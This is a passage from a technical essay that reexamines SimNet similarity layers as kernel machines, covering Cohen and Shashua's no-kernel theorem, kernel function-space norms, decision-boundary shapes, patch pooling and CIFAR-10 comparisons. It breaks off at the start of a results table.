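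For this family, g(s) = exp(−βs^(p/2)). Its derivatives alternate in sign when p = 2, where g(s) = exp(−βs), and also for smaller p. When p exceeds 2, the second derivative is negative near s = 0, so the signs do not alternate. Applying the theorem to each coordinate separately shows that each factor exp(−β|xᵢ − zᵢ|^p) is a kernel for p up to 2. The product of these factors is also a kernel, because its features are the products of one feature from each factor.

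A layer with p = 4 is usable, and Cohen and Shashua allow training to set p. When p is above 2, the layer isn't a kernel machine in sense 1, because the similarity in its formula isn't a kernel, but it can still be one in sense 2. With one input coordinate, the function f(x) = exp(−(x − z)⁴) has a finite integral of f² + f′², so it belongs to the function space of the Laplacian kernel exp(−|x − z|), with norm about 1.36 for every template z. Every weighted sum of such functions belongs to the same space. With d coordinates, the norm of each term is about 1.36 to the power d, or about 480 for d = 20. Cohen and Shashua's "if and only if p ≤ 2" is correct about the generalised Gaussian formula, but the layer's sums can still lie in another kernel's function space when p is larger.

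### The Gaussian and exponential layers give the same classifiers

For p = 2 the distance layer turns out to be the inner-product layer in disguise, as long as the task is to choose among classes. Expanding the square gives

−|x − z|² + b = −|x|² + x·(2z) + (b − |z|²).

The term −|x|² is the same for every template and every class. Adding a number to every input of a log-mean-exp unit adds that number to its output. So the output for class r, with offsets b_rl, equals −|x|² plus the output of an inner-product layer with templates 2z_l and offsets b_rl − |z_l|². Subtracting |x|² from every class's output doesn't change which is largest.

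In terms of kernels, the same step is

exp(−β|x − z|²) = exp(−β|x|²) · exp(−β|z|²) · exp(2βx·z).

Hofmann and colleagues use this factorisation to prove that the Gaussian is a kernel. In a classifier, the first factor multiplies every class's kernel sum equally, so it cancels when the classes are compared, and the coefficients absorb the second. Conversely, an inner-product layer with templates v_l and offsets b_rl becomes a Gaussian layer with templates v_l/2 and offsets b_rl + |v_l|²/4. With the same number of templates, the two layers can therefore produce the same set of classifiers at every β.

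For example, let β = 1, with one input coordinate and templates 0 and 2. Give class A the offsets 0 and −3 and class B the offsets −1 and 0. The equivalent inner-product layer has templates 0 and 4, with offsets 0 and −7 for A and −1 and −4 for B. At x = 0.5 the outputs are:

| | Class A | Class B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian layer | −0.936 | −1.630 | 0.693 |
| Inner-product layer | −0.686 | −1.380 | 0.693 |

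Both outputs of the Gaussian layer are lower by 0.25, which is x². The gap between them is the same, so softmax gives the same probabilities and the same loss. This is a closer match than between a SimNet and an SVM, where the added constant changed the gaps.

Training can still lead the two layers to different classifiers. Moving a Gaussian template changes both the template and the offsets of the equivalent inner-product layer, so a gradient step in one set of parameters isn't a gradient step in the other. A penalty on the offsets also penalises different quantities in the two layers. SVM training differs because the factorisation preserves the norm but multiplies the value at x by exp(−β|x|²). At β = 1 and |x| = 2 that factor is about 0.018, so the same weight vector gives much smaller functional margins at points far from the origin.

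Cohen and Shashua use a similar cancellation to reach a weaker conclusion. They let β go to infinity, so that the template with the largest value of similarity plus offset decides the class. The points where one template scores higher than another form a half-space for inner products, and also for p = 2, because the |x|² terms cancel. The points where one template scores higher than all the others therefore form an intersection of half-spaces, a convex region with flat sides that they call a polytope, and each class occupies a union of such regions. They conclude that the Gaussian and exponential settings are "qualitatively equivalent". They compare the shapes of the regions in the limit, whereas the expansion above matches the classifiers one by one without taking a limit.

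The difference matters because the boundaries at finite β are usually curved. Suppose an inner-product layer has β = 1, templates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and kernel coefficients (2, 2, 1) for class A and (1, 1, 3) for class B. Class A wins where exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) > 2. The boundary is a smooth curve through the origin, so the region for B isn't a finite union of flat-sided pieces. With the same coefficients and exponents βx₁ and βx₂, the curve approaches a right-angled corner as β grows, and the expansion describes both the curve and the corner.

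### Where the identity fails

With a single output and a threshold, there is no second class to cancel the factor in x. For one template z, the points where exp(−β|x − z|²) exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1 form a ball around z, while the points where exp(βx·z) exceeds a positive threshold form a half-space. Poggio and Girosi draw this contrast between radial basis functions, which divide the input space with hyperspheres, and ordinary networks, which divide it with hyperplanes. The contrast holds for units with separate thresholds, but when two Gaussian units of equal width compete for a class, the boundary between them is a hyperplane.

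A single Gaussian output can therefore produce decisions that a single exponential output cannot. For example, one Gaussian template at 0 puts x = 0 above a threshold and x = ±1 below it, which the exponential output cannot do because it is convex. If all inputs have the same length, |x|² is a constant that the threshold can absorb, and the identity holds for single outputs as well.

For p other than 2, the expansion doesn't leave an inner product. For example, (x − z)⁴ contains x³z, x²z² and xz³, so the part that involves both x and z is not linear in x. For p = 1 and one coordinate, exp(−β|x − z|) equals exp(−βx) exp(βz) to the right of the template z and exp(βx) exp(−βz) to the left. A factor in x splits off on each side, but it changes at z, which differs between templates.

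The decision boundaries for p = 1 show the effect. Suppose two classes have one template each, at (0, 0) and (4, 2), with equal offsets. The boundary is the set of points at equal city-block distance from the two, whatever the value of β:

- for x₂ below 0, the vertical line x₁ = 3;
- for x₂ between 0 and 2, the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 3, which runs from (3, 0) to (1, 2);
- for x₂ above 2, the vertical line x₁ = 1.

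With p = 2 the boundary would be the straight line 2x₁ + x₂ = 5. With the bent boundary, neither class's region is convex. For example, (2.9, 0) and (0.9, 10) both belong to the first template, but their midpoint (1.9, 5) belongs to the second. Cohen and Shashua illustrate such piecewise linear boundaries for equal weights.

The effect of an offset also depends on p. With p = 2, changing an offset shifts the boundary, but each template still wins somewhere. With p = 1, the distances from a point to the two templates never differ by more than the distance between the templates, which is 6 here, so a template with an offset advantage greater than 6 wins everywhere.

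No exponential layer with finite β can reproduce the bent boundary exactly, however many templates it has. Along any straight line, the difference between two class sums is a sum of exponentials of one variable, which is zero either at finitely many points or everywhere. If the layer's boundary contains a segment of a line, it therefore contains the whole line, so it cannot follow x₁ = 3 up to a corner and then leave it. Within a bounded region, the layer can approximate the bent boundary arbitrarily closely, because differences of log-sum-exp functions can approximate any continuous function there, but it may need many more than two templates.

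## Distance templates with learned weights: what the no-kernel theorem proves

In the full SimNet layer, training sets the similarity weights as well as the templates. Each hidden unit has its own template z_l and its own weights u_l, and the output is

h(x) = σ(Σ_l α_l exp(−β Σᵢ u_li |xᵢ − z_li|^p)).

If all units shared one set of weights, this would be the unweighted layer with coordinate i of every input and template multiplied by uᵢ^(1/p). With separate weights, no single rescaling works for every unit, and the similarity isn't symmetric. Suppose two templates lie a distance 1 apart on a line, with weights 1 and 4, and let β = p = 1. The first template's unit outputs exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 at the second template, while the second template's unit outputs exp(−4) ≈ 0.02 at the first.

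A kernel might still exist on a larger set, whose elements are templates paired with their weights. Cohen and Shashua prove a theorem that rules out one version of this idea. They conclude that a kernel SVM can no longer represent the layer, and that the view of the layer's output as a neuron in feature space "no longer applies". The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support either conclusion in general.

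### Theorem 1

For any number of coordinates d and any constants c > 0 and p > 0, there are no maps Z and U and no kernel K on pairs (template, weights) such that

K((Z(x), U(x)), (z, u)) = exp(−c Σᵢ uᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢ|^p)

for every input x, every template z and every vector u of non-negative weights.

K compares two pairs, while a layer compares an input with a pair. The maps Z and U therefore turn each input into a pair, with Z assigning it a template and U assigning it weights. The theorem allows any such maps, however irregular. The constant c corresponds to β.

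In *Deep SimNets*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether some more elaborate kernel could express the layer as a simple kernel machine. They take the theorem to show that none can, and infer that multiple kernel learning, which selects the kernel during training, is "indeed necessary".

### The proof

Suppose K, Z and U exist. Let ψ be the feature map of K, and let v(x) = ψ(Z(x), U(x)) be the feature vector of the encoded input.

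1. Encoded inputs have length at most 1. Putting the pair (Z(x), U(x)) in place of (z, u) gives |v(x)|² = exp(−c Σ U(x)ᵢ |xᵢ − Z(x)ᵢ|^p), and the exponent is never positive.

2. Z(x) = x. Compare the input Z(x) with the pair (Z(x), U(x)). All the differences are zero, so v(Z(x))·v(x) = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two vectors of length at most 1 can have inner product 1 only if they are the same unit vector. Every unit therefore takes the same value at x and at Z(x). But the unit with template x and all weights equal to 1 has the value 1 at x and a smaller value everywhere else.

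3. U(x) is not the zero vector. If it were, v(x′)·v(x) would be 1 for every input x′. All inputs would then have the same feature vector, which step 2 has just excluded for any two different inputs.

4. Far-apart inputs are nearly orthogonal. The inner product v(x′)·v(x) is now exp(−c Σ U(x)ᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^p), which tends to 0 as all coordinates of x′ go to infinity. Choosing inputs one after another, each far enough from the earlier ones, gives any number n of unit vectors with inner products as small as we like.

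5. The pair with template 0 and zero weights has inner product exp(0) = 1 with every v(x). The average of the n vectors from step 4 has length about 1/√n, and its inner product with ψ(0, 0) is also 1. So ψ(0, 0) must have length at least about √n. Since n is arbitrary, no vector is long enough.

Cohen and Shashua carry out step 5 by bounding the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix. The average is a shorter way to reach the same contradiction. For example, let d = c = p = 1 and U(x) = 1 for every x. A hundred inputs spaced 10 apart have inner products of at most exp(−10), or about 0.00005, so the squared length of ψ(0, 0) would have to be at least about 100. With a million inputs, it would have to be at least about a million.

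### A fixed kernel for p = 1

The theorem concerns kernels on pairs. Sense 2 instead requires one kernel on the inputs themselves whose function space contains every function the layer can compute before the logarithm. For p = 1, such a kernel is easy to write down.

Start with one coordinate, and absorb β into the weight, so that a unit contributes the function f(x) = exp(−u|x − z|). Take the Laplacian kernel exp(−a|x − y|), with a fixed once and for all. Fang, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Characterization of Stable RKHSs with Sobolev Spaces*, give its norm on the half-line x > 0. In the scaling used here, the squared norm is

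(1/2a) [∫ f′² + a² ∫ f² + a·f(0)²].

The last term is the smallest amount that extending f to the left of zero can add to the squared norm. On the whole line, f needs no extension, so only the two integrals remain. For a = 1, this agrees with *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation* (2025), where half the Laplacian kernel reproduces the first-order Sobolev space, the space of functions that are square-integrable along with their first derivative.

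For the function f above, f′² = u²f² and the integral of f² is 1/u. The squared norm is therefore

(u/a + a/u)/2,

which is finite for every positive u. The function lies in the Laplacian kernel's space no matter how badly its width matches the kernel's.

A zero weight needs one addition. It turns the factor into the constant 1, whose square has an infinite integral, so the constant lies outside the space. Adding 1 to the kernel supplies a constant feature. For d coordinates, multiply the one-coordinate kernels together:

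κ(x, y) = Πᵢ (1 + exp(−a|xᵢ − yᵢ|)).

The features of κ are products of one feature from each coordinate, so its function space contains every product of one-coordinate functions. *On-line regression competitive with reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* uses the same construction, a tensor power, to extend Sobolev spaces to several coordinates. Every exponentiated hidden unit is such a product. If Φ is the feature map of κ, each unit equals w_l·Φ(x) for some vector w_l that depends on its template and weights, and so

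h(x) = σ(w·Φ(x)), with w = Σ α_l w_l.

This holds for all templates and all non-negative weights. The output is still a neuron in a fixed feature space, and learning the weights only changes which vectors w it can have.

In the unweighted layer, w was a combination of the templates' own feature vectors. Here it generally isn't. For one coordinate and u > 0,

exp(−u|x − z|) = (u/a) exp(−a|x − z|) + ((a² − u²)/2a) ∫ exp(−u|y − z|) exp(−a|x − y|) dy.

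The right-hand side is a kernel sum with one stored point at the template and a continuum of stored points around it. When the unit is narrower than the kernel, the points in the continuum have negative coefficients. For u = 2a, the template has coefficient 2 and the surrounding points subtract the excess. No finite set of stored points can replace the continuum, because between stored points a finite sum of Laplacian terms is a combination of exp(ax) and exp(−ax), which cannot equal exp(−ux) unless u = a. So with this kernel, the layer satisfies sense 2 but not sense 1.

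The product form of κ matters. For the kernel exp(−a|x − y|) with Euclidean distance in an odd number d of dimensions, *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) gives a norm that involves derivatives up to order (d + 1)/2. In three dimensions, that includes second derivatives. A unit with p = 1 and all weights positive has a crease along the plane x₁ = z₁, where its second derivative isn't square-integrable, so the kernel's space doesn't contain it.

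The result for sense 2 also holds for exponents other than p = 1. The function exp(−u|x − z|^p) and its derivative are square-integrable for every p above ½, so κ also works for those exponents, even if each unit learns its own p. For a fixed p of ½ or less, we can replace |xᵢ − yᵢ| in κ with |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p. So every layer to which Theorem 1 applies has a fixed kernel in sense 2.

### Which conditions the theorem depends on

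The theorem's conclusion can fail if any of three conditions changes.

Zero weights are one of them. Let p = 1 and allow only positive weights. Encode each input x as the pair (x, (1, …, 1)), set a = c, and define K on two pairs as the inner product, in the Laplacian kernel's space, of the functions that the two units compute. K is a kernel because it is an inner product. The encoded input corresponds to the function exp(−c Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|) of y, which is the Laplacian kernel with one argument fixed at x. The inner product of this function with any function f in the space is f(x), which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, call the reproducing property. So for every positive u, K satisfies the equation that Theorem 1 rules out.

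In one coordinate, two pairs with the same template and weights u and u′ have the kernel value

K = (1 + uu′)/(u + u′).

The squared length of a pair's feature vector is then (1 + u²)/(2u). It is about 50 at u = 0.01 and grows without limit as u approaches zero. This is the infinite length that arises in step 5 of the proof.

What happens at other exponents depends on how the kernel's function space changes with its width. *On the Inclusion Relation of Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Zhang and Zhao, 2011) gives a test for kernels that depend only on x − y. Each kernel is written as a mixture of waves, with a density over frequencies. The function space of a kernel K contains that of a kernel L exactly when L's density is at most a constant multiple of K's. For p below 2, the density of exp(−a|x − y|^p) falls off like the frequency to the power −(1 + p) for every a. All widths therefore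 have the same function space, and the construction with positive weights works for every p below 2.

For p = 2 the density is itself Gaussian, and its rate of decay depends on a. The theorem still holds when zero weights are excluded, because no single Gaussian kernel's space contains arbitrarily narrow Gaussians. It fails again if the weights also have an upper limit M. Inputs can then be encoded with weights just below M, because every allowed weight is less than twice the encoding weight, which is the membership condition derived below.

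Step 4 needs inputs arbitrarily far apart, so it does not apply to bounded inputs such as pixel values. On an interval of length L, the constant function 1 belongs to the Laplacian kernel's space, with squared norm 1 + aL/2. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) notes that, more generally, Sobolev spaces on bounded regions contain the constant functions. For p = 1 and inputs in a box, the kernel on pairs therefore exists even with zero weights. By contrast, *An explicit description of the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2006) shows that the Gaussian kernel's space contains no constant except zero on any set with a non-empty interior, bounded or not.

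The third condition is that inputs must become template–weight pairs, but the idea of a kernel machine doesn't require this. A kernel can be defined on a set that contains both inputs and pairs as separate kinds of element. Each input x has the feature vector Φ(x) from the fixed kernel κ, and each pair has the vector w_l that represents its unit. The kernel value of an input and a pair is then exactly exp(−c Σ uᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|), for all inputs and all non-negative weights. The layer's formula becomes a kernel sum over n stored elements, as in sense 1, except that the stored elements are pairs rather than possible inputs.

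Theorem 1 therefore rules out only one way of arranging the kernel, so Cohen and colleagues go too far when they interpret it to mean that no more elaborate kernel will work.

### The cost in norm

Sense 2 holds "at some norm", and here that norm can be very large. It is a product over coordinates, so small mismatches compound quickly. The table gives the squared norm of one unit under a kernel with parameter a, when every coordinate has the same ratio u/a. The patches in Cohen and Shashua's image experiments had 108 coordinates.

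| u/a | Laplacian, p = 1, per coordinate | Laplacian, 108 coordinates | Gaussian, p = 2, per coordinate | Gaussian, 108 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.125 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 1.512 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.155 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/2 | 1.083 | 5,700 | 1.155 | 6 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 1.25 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | infinite | infinite |

A twofold mismatch in all 108 coordinates multiplies the number of examples in Bartlett and Mendelson's bound by 1.25¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. In five coordinates the factor is about 3. If all units share the same mismatch in a coordinate, changing the value of a for that coordinate removes it, so only variation between units increases the norm. If the weights in a coordinate range over a factor of four, the best a is their geometric mean, and the units with the largest and smallest weights are then off by a factor of two.

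These figures are for the plain Laplacian kernel, which has K(x, x) = 1. The kernel κ, which has extra constant features to allow zero weights on unbounded inputs, has κ(x, x) = 2^d. Scaling κ so that κ(x, x) = 1 multiplies every squared norm by another 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³².

Zhang and Zhao find that the Laplacian spaces of two widths contain the same functions, but changing the width can multiply a function's squared norm by up to the ratio of the widths to the power d. For a ratio of two, this maximum factor is 2¹⁰⁸, compared with 1.25¹⁰⁸ for the unit.

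For p = 2, the squared norm of exp(−u(x − z)²) under the kernel exp(−a(x − y)²) is

a/√(u(2a − u)).

It comes from dividing the function's squared frequency density by the kernel's frequency density and integrating. The integral converges only for u below 2a, because a narrower function has too much weight at high frequencies. Steinwart and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole spaces, that a narrow Gaussian kernel's space strictly contains a wider one's. *Approximation beats concentration?* (2018) likewise finds that widening the kernel shrinks the space and adds no new functions. Steinwart and colleagues also give the exact worst-case factor for moving a function from the wider kernel's space to the narrower one's. In squared norm it is (a/u)^(d/2), or √2 per coordinate when u = a/2, compared with 1.155 for a single template.

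The inclusion between whole spaces fails when u exceeds a, but the unit stays in the kernel's space until u reaches 2a. If the weights have no upper limit, no Gaussian kernel's space contains all the units with p = 2. The Laplacian kernel's space does, because it contains every Gaussian kernel's space, as Zhang and Zhao show. The squared norm per coordinate is then at least √(π/2), about 1.25, and it reaches that minimum when a = √u. Over 108 coordinates, even the best-matched unit has a squared norm of about 4 × 10¹⁰.

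Another kernel might give smaller norms, but the largest norm would still grow exponentially with d. Let p = 1, put every template at 0, and let each weight be either ½ or 2, which gives 2^d possible units. For any kernel with K(x, x) ≤ 1, at least one of these units has a squared norm of about 1.067^d or more.

To see why, suppose that all the norms are at most B. Let the inputs be random with independent coordinates, each equal to 0 with probability 0.92 and to 0.71 with probability 0.08. Let the table's entry for inputs x and y be the average of f(x)f(y) over all 2^d units f, multiplied by the square roots of the probabilities of x and y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that B is at least the sum of the square roots of the table's eigenvalues. The table is a product over coordinates, so this sum is the d-th power of its value for one coordinate, which is about 1.033, or √1.067.

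At 108 coordinates this lower limit is about 1,000, far below the Laplacian kernel's 3 × 10¹⁰, and the best fixed kernel's value could lie anywhere between the two. Neither number is a count of the examples a kernel method would need.

### Curved boundaries, and a kernel machine for p = 2

Learned weights also change the shape of the regions that the layer can assign to a class. With p = 2, two units with templates z and z′, weights u and u′, and offsets b and b′ tie where

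Σᵢ [uᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − u′ᵢ(xᵢ − z′ᵢ)²] = b − b′.

The coefficient of xᵢ² is uᵢ − u′ᵢ. With equal weights all the squares cancel and the boundary is flat. With unequal weights it is a quadric, a surface defined by a second-degree equation, and its axes run parallel to the coordinate axes because no products xᵢxⱼ appear. For the templates (0, 0) and (3, 0) with equal offsets:

| Weights of (0, 0) | Weights of (3, 0) | Boundary |
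|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | the line x₁ = 1.5 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | the circle (x₁ + 3)² + x₂² = 18 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 1) | the parabola x₂² = 9 − 6x₁ |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | the hyperbola (x₁ + 3)² − x₂² = 18 |

In the second row, the template with the larger weights wins only inside the circle, and the other template wins outside it. In the last row, the template (3, 0) wins in two separate regions. One contains the template itself, and the other lies on the far side of (0, 0). The second region includes the point (−10, 0), where the weighted squared distance is 200 to (0, 0) and 169 to (3, 0).

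Cohen and Shashua describe these surfaces in the limit of large β. With only two templates, the boundary between two classes, if there is one, is a quadric at every β, because the class scores are equal where the ratio of two exponentials equals a constant.

For p = 1 the boundaries are made of flat pieces, and Cohen and Shashua's illustrations show that a template with uniformly high weights has a small region around it. In the earlier example with templates (0, 0) and (4, 2), raising both weights of the second template to 3 changes the boundary from a bent line across the plane to a quadrilateral around (4, 2), with corners at (2.5, 2), (4, 5), (7, 2) and (4, 0.5).

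Cohen and Shashua take the richer shapes as a sign of a "higher abstraction level" than inner products give, which is consistent with the higher accuracy they measured with learned weights. Learned weights can also reduce the number of templates needed. In the limit of large β with p = 2, two weighted templates can produce an exact circle, while an unweighted layer can only approximate it with straight sides. With one template inside the circle and the rest around it, the unweighted layer needs 23 outer templates, one per side, to make a polygon that contains the circle and never extends more than 1% of the radius beyond it.

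But curved boundaries don't take the layer outside kernel machines. Expanding the square in a single unit gives

−Σ uᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)² = Σ (2uᵢzᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (−uᵢ)xᵢ² − Σ uᵢzᵢ².

The first two sums form an inner product between the vector s(x) = (x₁, …, x_d, x₁², …, x_d²) and a stored vector t with entries 2uᵢzᵢ and −uᵢ. The last sum doesn't depend on x, so the offset can absorb it. The weighted layer with p = 2 is therefore an inner-product layer applied to s(x), and its output is

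h(x) = σ(Σ α′_l exp(β s(x)·t_l)), with α′_l = α_l exp(−β Σᵢ u_li z_li²).

This is a kernel sum with the exponential kernel on 2d coordinates and one stored point per template, even when weights are zero. For example, the circle in the table is the flat surface 6x₁ + x₁² + x₂² = 9 in the coordinates of s(x).

Conversely, any reduced multiclass SVM with the exponential kernel on s(x) can be turned into a weighted SimNet that computes the same classifier. Adding a constant to all the SVM's coefficients makes them positive, as before. Subtracting a large enough number M from the entries of the stored points that multiply xᵢ² makes those entries negative. This multiplies every class's sum by exp(−βM|x|²), so the class with the largest sum stays the same. Each stored point then has the form (2uᵢzᵢ, −uᵢ) with positive weights uᵢ, which gives a weighted SimNet with the same number of templates. The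 two models can therefore represent exactly the same classifiers, although Cohen and Shashua concluded that a kernel SVM cannot represent the weighted layer.

A difference in sign keeps Theorem 1 from excluding this kernel. The stored point for a pair has −uᵢ, which is never positive, in the positions where the input has xᵢ², which is never negative. Encoding the input as a pair would require negative weights, which the theorem doesn't allow.

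The same expansion works for every even p, with all powers of xᵢ up to the p-th as inputs. For p = 4 it turns the layer into a sum of exponential kernels, even though exp(−β Σ|xᵢ − zᵢ|⁴) is not a kernel itself.

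## The same layer on image patches: pooling and the CIFAR-10 experiments

Convolutional networks, and the SimNets designed for images, cut a picture into small overlapping patches and compare each patch, rather than the whole picture, with the same set of templates. Cohen and Shashua moved a 6 × 6 pixel window across each 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 picture one pixel at a time. This gives 27 × 27 = 729 patches per picture, each with 108 numbers (36 pixels in three colours). A layer with n templates computes n similarities for every patch.

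A pooling step reduces the number of similarities by dividing the image into a few regions, such as quadrants, and replacing each template's similarities within a region with a single value. In a SimNet, that value is their log-mean-exp with parameter β₁. The output unit for class r adds an offset b_rlq to the pooled value for each template l and region q, then takes the log-mean-exp over all templates and regions with parameter β₂.

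### Merging pooling and output

If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the two steps merge into one. Suppose β = 1 and one region contains the similarities ln 1 and ln 3, while another contains ln 5 and ln 7. Pooling each region gives ln 2 and ln 6, and the log-mean-exp of those is ln 4. Taking log-mean-exp over all four similarities also gives ln 4, because the average of 1, 3, 5 and 7 is 4. The steps still merge when there are offsets, since adding b to a pooled value is the same as adding b to every similarity in its region. If the regions differ in size, patches in smaller regions get more weight, but the offsets can compensate for this.

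With similarity weights of 1, the output for class r is therefore the usual increasing function σ applied to

Σ_q Σ_l α_rlq Σ_(i in q) K(xᵢ, z_l),

where xᵢ is the patch at position i, α_rlq = exp(βb_rlq), and K is the exponential or generalised Gaussian kernel from before.

### One kernel for whole images

This is a sum of kernel values between patches, whereas a kernel machine that classifies images needs a kernel between images. Cohen and Shashua construct one by adding an artificial "null" patch, whose kernel value with every patch, itself included, is 0. The extended K is still a kernel, because the null patch can have the zero vector as its feature vector. The kernel between two images X and X′ is then

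**K**(X, X′) = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x′ᵢ),

with one term per position. Its feature vector for an image is the list of all the patches' feature vectors, joined end to end.

For each template and region, the stored point is an image with a copy of z_l at every position in the region and null patches elsewhere. With four positions and two regions, one such image is (z, z, null, null), and its kernel value with X is K(x₁, z) + K(x₂, z). The output is a weighted sum of these values, so the layer is a reduced kernel machine in sense 1. With 400 templates and four regions, it has 1,600 stored images. These need not be possible photographs, because neighbouring patches of a real picture share most of their pixels, and neighbouring copies of one template usually give the same pixel different values.

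The SimNet kernel has no tolerance for small shifts, because it only compares patches at the same position. The tolerance comes from repeating a template throughout a region, so that an ear gets the same score wherever it appears in the quadrant. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues, 2014) builds the tolerance into the kernel. Its kernel compares patches at every pair of positions and weights each comparison by a Gaussian function of the distance between them, so closer pairs count more. If the Gaussian is narrow enough, only the comparisons at the same position remain, as in the SimNet kernel.

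### When the two parameters differ

Cohen and Shashua also tried the two steps in reverse order. At each patch, log-mean-exp with β₁ combines the templates into a score for each class, and log-mean-exp with β₂ then combines the scores across patches. With β₁ = β₂, this gives the same classifier as before. They found that equal parameters did significantly worse than letting β₂ go to 0, though they don't say by how much. Their best setting was β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

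Write S_r(xᵢ) for the kernel sum Σ_l α_rlq K(xᵢ, z_l) at one patch, with q the region that contains it. With D patches and β₂ = 0, the class score is the average

(1/β₁D) Σᵢ ln(S_r(xᵢ)/n).

The logarithm now applies to each patch separately, which can change the decision. Suppose an image has two patches, with kernel sums 9 and 1 for class A and 4 and 4 for class B. With equal parameters, the layer adds the sums, so A wins by 10 to 8. Averaging the logarithms ranks the classes by the product of their sums, so B wins by 16 to 9. This favors classes with support across the whole image, because a very good match on one patch does less to make up for a bad match on another.

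The score is no longer a kernel sum in **K**, and it can lie outside that kernel's function space. For example, with single-pixel patches, the exponential kernel with β₁ = 1, and templates 0 and 1, the score of a patch x is ln(1 + exp(x)), up to a constant. This function is outside the exponential kernel's space because its power series converges only for |x| < π, while every function in the space has a power series that converges for all x.

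However, the score does satisfy sense 1 with a different kernel. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product of all the S_r(xᵢ). Multiplying this product out gives one term for each way of assigning a template to every position, and each term is a coefficient times a product of patch kernels. A product of kernels is a kernel, so the score is again a fixed increasing function of a kernel sum. But this sum needs an impractical number of stored images, one for each assignment. With 400 templates and 729 patches, there are 400⁷²⁹ of them, or about 10¹⁸⁹⁷.

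A classical machine with this product kernel would be nearly useless because the kernel gives almost any two photographs a similarity near zero. Even if two images had a kernel value of 0.9 at every patch, the product of those values would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. The network can learn because 1,600 offsets per class determine all the coefficients, a restriction that isn't part of the kernel. For a ratio such as β₂ = β₁/2, the score contains square roots of kernel sums, so this expansion doesn't apply.

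### Depth and the kernel

So far, the templates have been applied to raw pixels. In a deeper network, the upper layer takes the lower layer's outputs g(X) as inputs, so its kernel on images is K(g(X), g(X′)). This kernel changes whenever training changes g.

Moving a template in the lower layer can change the upper layer's kernel value for the same two inputs. Suppose the lower layer is a single unit that returns −|x − z|, where z is its template, and the upper layer uses the Laplacian kernel with β = 1. If z = 0, the inputs 0 and 2 produce the outputs 0 and −2, and their kernel value is exp(−2), or about 0.14. If z = 1, both inputs produce −1, so their kernel value is 1 and the upper layer gives the same output for both, wherever its own templates lie.

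Depth alone doesn't have this effect. The kernel of Mairal and colleagues has several layers and is still fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Its lower kernel sends each patch to a point in a feature space, and its upper kernel compares small neighbourhoods of such points. The definition contains patch sizes and kernel widths but no trained weights. Since the feature spaces are infinite-dimensional, they approximate the Gaussian kernel by a finite sum,

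exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ²) ≈ Σ_l η_l exp(−|x − w_l|²/σ²) exp(−|x′ − w_l|²/σ²),

and choose the points w_l and the non-negative weights η_l to minimise the squared error on 300,000 pairs of patches. For patches and points of length 1, each exponential depends only on the inner product w_l·x and has a graph that resembles a ReLU. The approximation is thus a convolutional network, though one trained without labels. Only the SVM on top uses them. On CIFAR-10 their best single model classified 78.30% of the test images correctly, and a combination with a version that starts from image gradients reached 82.18%. In the same comparison, without extra training images, maxout reached 88.32%.

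Two years later, *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Mairal, 2016) used labels to train the filters of all layers. Each setting of the filters gives a different image kernel, so Mairal indexes the kernel by the filters. A nine-layer network of this kind had an error rate of 10.20% on CIFAR-10 and 2.04% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. He also reports a preliminary error rate of 14.2% on CIFAR-10 for a two-layer network trained without labels, with 16,384 filters in its upper layer. The two networks also differ in depth and width, so the gap between their error rates doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the kernel.

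Kernel units can also be stacked directly. In the simplest version tested in *Stacked Kernel Network* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2017), each hidden unit is one kernel value between the layer below and a learned point. With a Gaussian kernel, this makes a deep radial basis function network. More layers helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.37% with one layer to 97.21% with four, while on a small set of vowel recordings it rose from 61.68% to 65.43%.

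In *Deep Convolutional Networks are Hierarchical Kernel Machines*, Anselmi, Rosasco and colleagues (2015) argue that ordinary convolutional networks can be exactly equivalent to a hierarchy of kernel machines. Part of their argument relies on the kernel that every layer has, the inner product of its hidden values. Another part assumes that inputs and templates have length 1. Then x·z = 1 − |x − z|²/2, so any function of the inner product is also a function of distance, and combinations of ReLUs can form bumps that resemble Gaussians. They also show that averaging a kernel over shifted copies of the inputs gives another kernel, but max pooling doesn't meet the conditions of their theorems.

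Anselmi and colleagues say the machines should more properly be called HyperBF, after Poggio and Girosi's extension of radial basis functions, because training sets the centres and weights. Every layer of their hierarchy therefore has a kernel, but the kernel isn't chosen in advance. They also state that log-mean-exp pooling doesn't define a kernel in general, and cite Cohen and Shashua's Theorem 1. That theorem concerns learned similarity weights, not pooling. With equal weights and a single β, the pooled layer does have the kernel **K**.

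### The 2014 experiment

Cohen and Shashua tested the patch-scoring design on CIFAR-10, with p = 1 or 2 and up to 400 templates. They compared it with a convolutional network (ConvNet) that had one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and an output layer. They also compared it with a one-layer network from Coates, Ng and Lee (2011), which takes its templates from k-means, a clustering method that needs no labels, and trains a linear SVM on the pooled similarities.

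| Network | Templates | Cross-validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
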